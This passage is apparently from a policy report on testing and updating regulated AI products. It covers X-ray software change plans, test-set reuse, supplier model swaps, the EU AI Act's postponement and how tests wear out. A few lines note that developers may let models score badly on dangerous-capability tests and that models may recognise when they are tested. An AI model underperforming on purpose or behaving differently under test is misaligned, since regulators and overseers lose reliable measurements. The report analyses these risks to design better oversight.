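The remedy is also the same. The company divides its permitted error among the updates, so each of five updates gets 0.5%. For a product with no planned last update, Feng and colleagues apply the limit to a moving window, so a test's share of the error can be reused once the test is old enough. This lets the company keep updating the product, but wrong approvals can still accumulate over many years. The researchers suggest that experts might do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in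 between.

New images are expensive, so companies are tempted to reuse the old test set. Suppose a version with a true sensitivity of 85% catches 309 of the 363 urgent cases, 13 fewer than it needs to pass. If the developers study the 54 images it missed and adjust the program until it catches 13 of them, it will pass, even if it is no better for any other patient. They can do something similar without seeing the images, by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

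Computer scientists have proposed ways to keep a test set reliable over more uses. The *Ladder*, which Blum and Hardt devised in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best score so far is 88% and the margin is 2 points. If a new version scores 89%, the Ladder still reports 88%, so the developers cannot tell whether their last adjustment helped on the test set.

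The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues published the same year, compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developers see only the training score, which tells them almost nothing new about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developers see the held-out score with random noise added. The method allows a fixed number of these noisy scores, after which the developers must retire the held-out set.

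Both methods work best with large test sets. With 363 urgent cases, luck alone typically shifts a score by about 2 points, so a margin or noise large enough to hide that shift would also hide many real improvements. Neither method helps once developers have seen the images. Feng and colleagues add that neither can evaluate an update that uses information missing from the original set, such as a blood test. The old images may also no longer represent the hospital's patients. These methods are useful for choosing between versions during development, but a final test still needs new cases.

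### A change plan for the X-ray program

The company could ask the FDA to authorise up to five updates before a full review. Its plan might list these changes:

| Planned change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new images or adjust the cut-off, at most twice a year | All four original pass marks on new images, with sensitivity less than 3 points below that of any released version |
| Accept images from another type of portable machine | Sensitivity shown to exceed 80% on images from that machine, and no loss on the others |
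| Work with another hospital's viewing software | Identical scores on stored images, and every flagged image moves to the front in a mock reading room |

The comparison with older versions determines the size of the test. If two versions are equally good, the number of urgent cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = (2.58 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of urgent cases on which the two versions disagree, and m is the permitted loss. The 2.58 corresponds to an error of 0.5% for each update. If the versions disagree on 5% of cases, a permitted loss of 3 percentage points requires about 650 urgent cases, and a permitted loss of 2 points requires about 1,460. Both numbers would rise if cases from the same hospital resembled one another. Comparing the new version with several old ones would make it somewhat harder to pass.

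With a margin of 3 points, the six hospitals would take about 108 days to collect the cases. The update would then run silently at those hospitals for 40 days under the stopping rule from the staged trial. That makes 148 days, so two updates a year are feasible. Each hospital would keep the previous version installed, and the plan would specify how many missed cases would require the company to restore it.

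The plan does not cover reading children's X-rays, detecting another condition, outlining the collapsed lung or drafting reports. The company could use the same document in the EU, where the notified body would have to assess it as part of the first conformity assessment. EU medical device law has its own rules on significant changes, so acceptance under the AI Act might not be enough.

### When a supplier changes its model

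A plan for the provider's own updates does not cover changes that another company makes. Suppose a later version of the X-ray program drafts reports using a supplier's general-purpose model, which it accesses over the internet. If the supplier replaces that model, the drafts could start leaving out urgent findings even though the X-ray company has changed nothing.

According to CERRE, whether the replacement counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the first conformity assessment anticipated it. The X-ray company's contract should name an exact version of the model, guarantee that version's availability for a set period, and require enough notice to test the next one. The company could instead run its own copy of an open model, which nobody else can alter, but it would then have to deal with security faults itself.

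Article 25 of the AI Act requires some suppliers to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. Since the European Union's July amendment, these have expressly included suppliers of AI models. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article does not mention notice of changes, so the provider has to ask for it.

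The company should also check the model itself. Each night it could send the model 500 stored cases with urgent findings and count the drafts that omit the finding. If the usual omission rate is 2%, it should expect about 10 omissions. An alarm set to go off at 20 or more would do so by chance on about 0.3% of nights, or roughly once a year. If a new model omitted 6% of findings, the alarm would have about a 98% chance of going off on the first night.

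This check can miss a change that affects only some requests. CERRE describes how providers try out new versions on a random selection of users. If the supplier sent only 5% of requests to the new model, about 25 of the 500 cases would reach it, and the higher error rate would add only one omission on average. The contract should therefore exclude the company's requests from such experiments.

Even a well-tested update to one product can disrupt another that uses its results. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for those rated high-risk. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. Some patients may then move into a lower category and get less sensitive alarms, although nobody has tested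 the alarms with the new ratings. The hospital is often the only party that knows the two programs are connected, so providers should announce changes in their programs' outputs, and hospitals should retest the combination.

### Products that keep learning in use

A product that learns continuously may never stay the same long enough for anyone to test it. If the X-ray program adapted separately to each hospital, a single hospital would need about a year to collect enough urgent cases for a test, and the program would have changed long before the year ended.

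The easiest solution is to let the program learn in the background while staff use a fixed version, and to release the new version only after it passes a test. This turns continual learning into ordinary updates, but the program adapts more slowly.

If the product has to adapt immediately, the provider can test the learning process instead of one finished version. For example, it could take a year of stored X-rays from each of 30 hospitals, let a separate copy of the program learn from each hospital's images in their original order, and regularly test every copy on images it hasn't learned from. The pass mark should apply to the worst copy, since an average could hide a hospital where learning made the program worse. The provider should also feed in some bad data, such as a week of wrong diagnoses, to see how much worse the program gets and whether it recovers. The results support only as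 much change as the test covered, so the product needs a built-in limit that stops learning beyond that point.

Stored data cannot show how the program's decisions will affect what it learns later. Suppose a hospital has 360 urgent cases in a year, and the program flags 324 of them, or 90%. Radiologists read unflagged images less carefully and miss 12 of the other 36 cases. If the program learns from their reports, it treats those 12 collapsed lungs as normal, which may teach it to miss more like them. Its measured sensitivity also rises to 324 out of 348, or 93%, because the 12 missed cases are no longer counted as urgent. To prevent this, a second radiologist has to recheck a random sample of unflagged images for as long as the program keeps learning.

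## Keeping the tests and standards up to date

Even a provider that retests every version of its product may be testing against outdated rules. New products do things that rule-makers never considered, and developers gradually learn what the official tests contain. Rule-makers need to be able to change the rules, but not so often that companies can't plan their tests.

### Where to put the detail

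The EU usually puts lasting goals in the law and leaves the measurable detail to standards. The AI Act can require "an appropriate level of accuracy" for decades while a committee of engineers changes how accuracy is measured. But standards can take longer to write than laws. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, arrived in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are still in preparation.

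A law can also refer to the state of the art, so that the requirement rises as practice improves, without an amendment. The EU's July amendment does this for the safeguards on image generators, for the help that suppliers owe to providers of high-risk systems, and for the security of sensitive data used to look for bias. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects that the law does not define "state-of-the-art" security. A provider has to guess what it means and may learn that it guessed wrong only when an authority or a court disagrees. A regulator could reduce the guesswork by publishing a dated list each year of the methods it considers current.

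Codes of practice are faster to produce than standards. The code for general-purpose models came out less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, while by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. But following a code gives a company no presumption of conformity, and companies can decline to sign it.

The lists of regulated uses are in annexes, which the Commission can amend by *delegated act*. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the conditions for changing Annex III. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can remove a use only if that use no longer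 poses a significant risk and removing it does not reduce overall protection.

This power has achieved little so far. The Commission must check the list every year, but it missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) followed in May 2026. Member states generally told the Commission that changes would be premature because the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Smith's *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (2026) notes that the Commission found no amendments necessary. It only flagged self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring, though Smith blames such products for documented deaths in Europe.

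On a literal reading, the postponement also prevents the Commission from adding a use to the high-risk list before December 2027, because Article 7, which grants that power, is in the part of the Act that now applies from that date. The Commission's five-year mandate to add uses began in August 2024.

Ordinary legislation was quicker in at least one case. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers added a ban to a bill they were already negotiating, and the ban applied from 2 December. This worked because lawmakers happened to have a suitable bill, which a designer cannot count on.

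### The EU postponement

The duties for high-risk AI became law in August 2024, and most were due to apply two years later. Standards, national authorities and notified bodies were supposed to be ready by then. In July 2025, with the standards already late, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025).

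In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Providers would then have had six months to comply for Annex III uses and twelve for Annex I products, with final dates in case the confirmation never came. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

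| Duty | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk requirements for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| A working sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

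The European Union explained in the regulation's recitals that it delayed the duties because standards, common specifications, guidance and the national authorities were behind schedule. Starting on time, it wrote, would have risked making the duties less effective and could have made compliance significantly more expensive.

This argument is strongest for products that need a notified body. If no notified body is ready to assess a biometric system, its provider cannot get a certificate, however good the system is. The argument is weaker for recruitment or credit software, whose providers assess their own products. Without a standard, they would have had to choose their own tests, but the Act lets them do that anyway. Lawmakers could have started some duties on time, such as fixing and recording pass marks before a test. In January, the EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), similarly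 asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for certain obligations, such as transparency.

The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that companies were mainly responsible for holding up the standards they then complained were missing. Whether or not anyone delayed the work deliberately, companies that help to write the standards can gain by being slow if missing standards postpone a duty. The Commission's first proposal would have written this incentive into the law, at least until the final dates. BEUC asked that any extension be unconditional, limited in time and non-renewable. Lawmakers met the first two demands, but nothing prevents them from passing another extension.

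Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU postponed them instead of reducing them. Both sides have a point, because the extra time will help only if the missing pieces arrive. By October 2026, three of the 16 months added for Annex III had passed, and there was still no harmonised standard for accuracy.

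The delay is also longer for some products than the table shows, because systems already on sale are exempt as long as they remain unchanged. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for years.

The EU's public database of high-risk systems has also been delayed. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that it will not open until the second half of 2027. Providers that run their own real-world trials must register them in that database, so it is unclear how they can comply before it opens unless the Commission provides a temporary alternative.

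Lawmakers could avoid much of this delay by setting a deadline for replacing late standards as well as one for complying with the law. The AI Act already lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are late. If the Act had required the Commission to publish them a year before the duties began, a slow standards committee would have lost its influence over the content rather than delaying the duties.

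### Deciding when to look again

The simplest way to trigger a review is to set a date for it. The European Commission's *Article 112* schedules a yearly check of the AI Act's listed uses and bans, a report on the eight areas by August 2028, and a review of the whole Act by August 2029. The report and the full review are then repeated every four years. The July amendment changed when the duties start but not these dates, so the report on the eight areas is due only eight months after the Annex III duties begin, when there will be little experience to report. Review dates should be counted from the day a duty starts to apply.

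An expiry date is stricter, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. By contrast, the Commission's power to amend the annexes lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it can continue without anyone examining it. An expiry date forces a rule's supporters to defend it, but a useful safety test could disappear because legislators were busy. One compromise is that after the expiry date, passing the old test is no longer enough for approval but is still required until a replacement is ready.

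The AI Act requires extra tests of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match the abilities of a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computation, without triggering the extra tests. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

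A capability level is a more direct trigger. A regulator could require, for example, that any model able to break into a small test network also be tested on a large, defended one. This trigger keeps pace with the technology automatically. But it depends on the result of the first test, and developers have some reason to let their models score badly on it.

Regulators can also learn from sandboxes. If several projects run into the same gap, such as how to obtain consent in an emergency, the authority can ask lawmakers or a standards committee to fill it. Sandboxes mostly attract volunteers with new products, so they are less likely to reveal what is wrong with the tests for ordinary ones. The lessons can also end up in a report that nobody acts on. To prevent this, the regime could require the committee to answer each recommendation publicly within, say, six months.

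### Release pace and review time

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. That is much faster than any of the official processes:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| First harmonised standard under the AI Act, from request to publication | 41 months |
| Period for objections to a delegated act | 3 to 6 months |
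| US government access to a model before its release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Google DeepMind's releases in autumn 2026 | One about every 12 days |

If all four models had qualified for the American scheme and each review had taken the full 30 days, the reviews would have added up to 120 days of work in 49 days. Testers would have been reviewing two or three models from one company at any time, while other developers were releasing models too. They would have needed far more staff or had to rush.

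Much of that work does not need repeating, because models in the same family usually share their main training run and their developer's procedures. A regime could divide the work like this:

| Once per model family | At every release |
|---|---|
| The developer's security and its procedures for incidents | A short set of capability tests |
| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | The safeguards on the version the public will use |
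| Full capability tests with specialist experts | The tools and permissions the model receives |
| Whether the test environments are realistic and properly closed | How often the model recognises a test |

Suppose a full review takes 30 days and a short one takes five. One full review and three short ones would take 45 days, so a single team could have reviewed the four models in seven weeks. If one of the short reviews revealed a large jump in ability and led to another full review, the total would be 75 days.

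The regulator has to define a model family itself, because companies choose model names for marketing reasons. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's general index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. A gain of that size is a good reason to repeat the full tests, even though the index measures general ability and not danger. The regulator should also compare each release with the last model that had a full review, so that it catches a large change made in small steps.

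### When a test wears out

A test is useful only if safe and unsafe products get different results. When nearly every product passes, the products may have become safer, or developers may have tuned them to pass the test without making them safer, and the pass rate alone does not show which.

In the earlier example of 1,000 products, 100 of them unsafe, the test caught 80% of the unsafe products and passed 95% of the safe ones, so 87.5% of all products passed.

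| | Products that pass | Chance that a product that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Products improve, and only 10 in 1,000 are unsafe | 94% | 0.2% |
| Developers learn the test, which now catches only 10% of unsafe products | 94.5% | 9.5% |

A rise in the pass rate to 94% could mean that products have become much safer or that the test has become almost worthless. A regulator can find out which by giving the same products new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If they score 98% on the old questions and 80% on 500 new ones, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The regulator can also submit a product with a known fault to see whether the test still catches it.

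If the products really have improved, the regulator should keep the test as a cheap minimum, because old faults can return. It should spend its money on harder tests. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has raised its requirements repeatedly. Fiat's Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. The car was still legal to sell, so stricter ratings could put pressure on manufacturers without taking existing models off the market.

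Tests of dangerous capabilities become outdated in a different way, because a high score suggests that a model may be dangerous. Anthropic described an example in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The company used automated tests to help judge whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of them that they could no longer help to rule out that ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. The survey was a reasonable stopgap, but the opinions of a developer's own employees are a poor substitute for a measurement. A regulator should commission the next test while the best models still fail half of the current one.

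### Public tests and secret tests

Test questions stay useful longer if they are kept secret. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition software this way. Developers submit it to NIST, which runs it on images that the developers never see. NIST also limits how often each developer may submit.

Secret sets still need replacing, and each replacement makes it harder to compare results over time. The regulator can solve this by running several products on both the old and the new set. If they average 92% on the old set and 88% on the new one, the new set is probably about four points harder, and a pass mark of 90% on the old set corresponds to roughly 86% on the new one. This works only if the old questions have not leaked. If they have, part of the gap will come from what developers learned from the leaked questions, and the regulator would set the new pass mark too low.

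Public tests have advantages. A small company can find out cheaply whether its product is likely to pass, and outside researchers can point out errors in the answer key. With a secret test, a company that fails may not be able to tell whether its product or the test was at fault.

The regulator can publish the topics, method, scoring rules, pass mark and some sample questions, and keep only the questions currently in use secret. It can publish each set of questions after retiring it, and let an independent expert examine the current set if a company appeals. Standards should be written openly, because they contain no test questions to protect and the European Ombudsman has already asked for more openness in how they are written.

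### Changing the rules without stranding companies

Frequent updates can do harm even when every update is an improvement. Suppose the X-ray company is halfway through collecting 1,016 urgent cases from 28 hospitals to show that its program's sensitivity exceeds 85%. The regulator then raises the threshold to 90%. If the program's true sensitivity is 90%, it now has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and collecting more cases will not help. The company has wasted its money, and other companies will hesitate to start large tests.

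A new mark should therefore apply only to tests that begin after a fixed date, with enough notice for companies to finish tests they have already started. For most medical software, 18 months' notice would be reasonable. The regulator also needs an exception for urgent dangers, but it should have to justify each use publicly so that the exception does not become routine.

Products already on sale also need a date after which the old test no longer counts. Letting companies rely on it forever gives them certainty but rewards those that never improve a product. The AI Act sets such a date, August 2030, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A similar deadline for systems sold to private buyers would have reduced the damage from the postponement.

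### Treating a new rule as an experiment

Regulators rarely know whether a new test makes products safer, and legal scholars have long proposed finding out by trying rules on a small scale first. Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) examines laws that apply to a limited group for a limited time and are evaluated at the end. To learn anything from such a law, legislators have to set its goals and measures in advance and keep a comparison group under the old rule. *Randomizing Law* (2011), by Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, goes further and proposes assigning rules at random, as researchers assign treatments in a drug trial.

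A regulator could test whether a trial with real users prevents faults that laboratory tests miss. It would choose at random which new products had to undergo the trial, then count serious faults in both groups during their first year on sale. If the trial cut the share of products with a serious fault from 20% to 10%, the regulator would need about 200 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate the FDA authorised AI devices in 2024, reaching the total of 400 would take more than two years. For products approved only a few times a year, such as driverless cars, a randomised comparison is not realistic.

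Companies might object that the law should treat them equally. The regulator can partly answer this by eventually requiring every company to run the test on trial, and choosing at random only which companies start first. Patients who use the untested products have a stronger objection, so the method suits tests whose value is uncertain rather than those that already catch serious faults.

Neither of the main recent reforms includes such a comparison. The EU postponed its requirements for all providers in a category at the same time. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, as Ziosi explains, but it took effect for all large developers on the same day. New York's law sets a different deadline for reporting incidents, but this will not provide a clean comparison either, because the two states' laws cover largely the same companies.

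A planned evaluation also has to be finished before the decision it is supposed to inform. In 2007 France began testing a new benefit for low-paid workers in 34 of its departments, with similar areas for comparison and three years to collect results. Parliament extended the benefit to the whole country in December 2008, five months before the evaluators published their final report.
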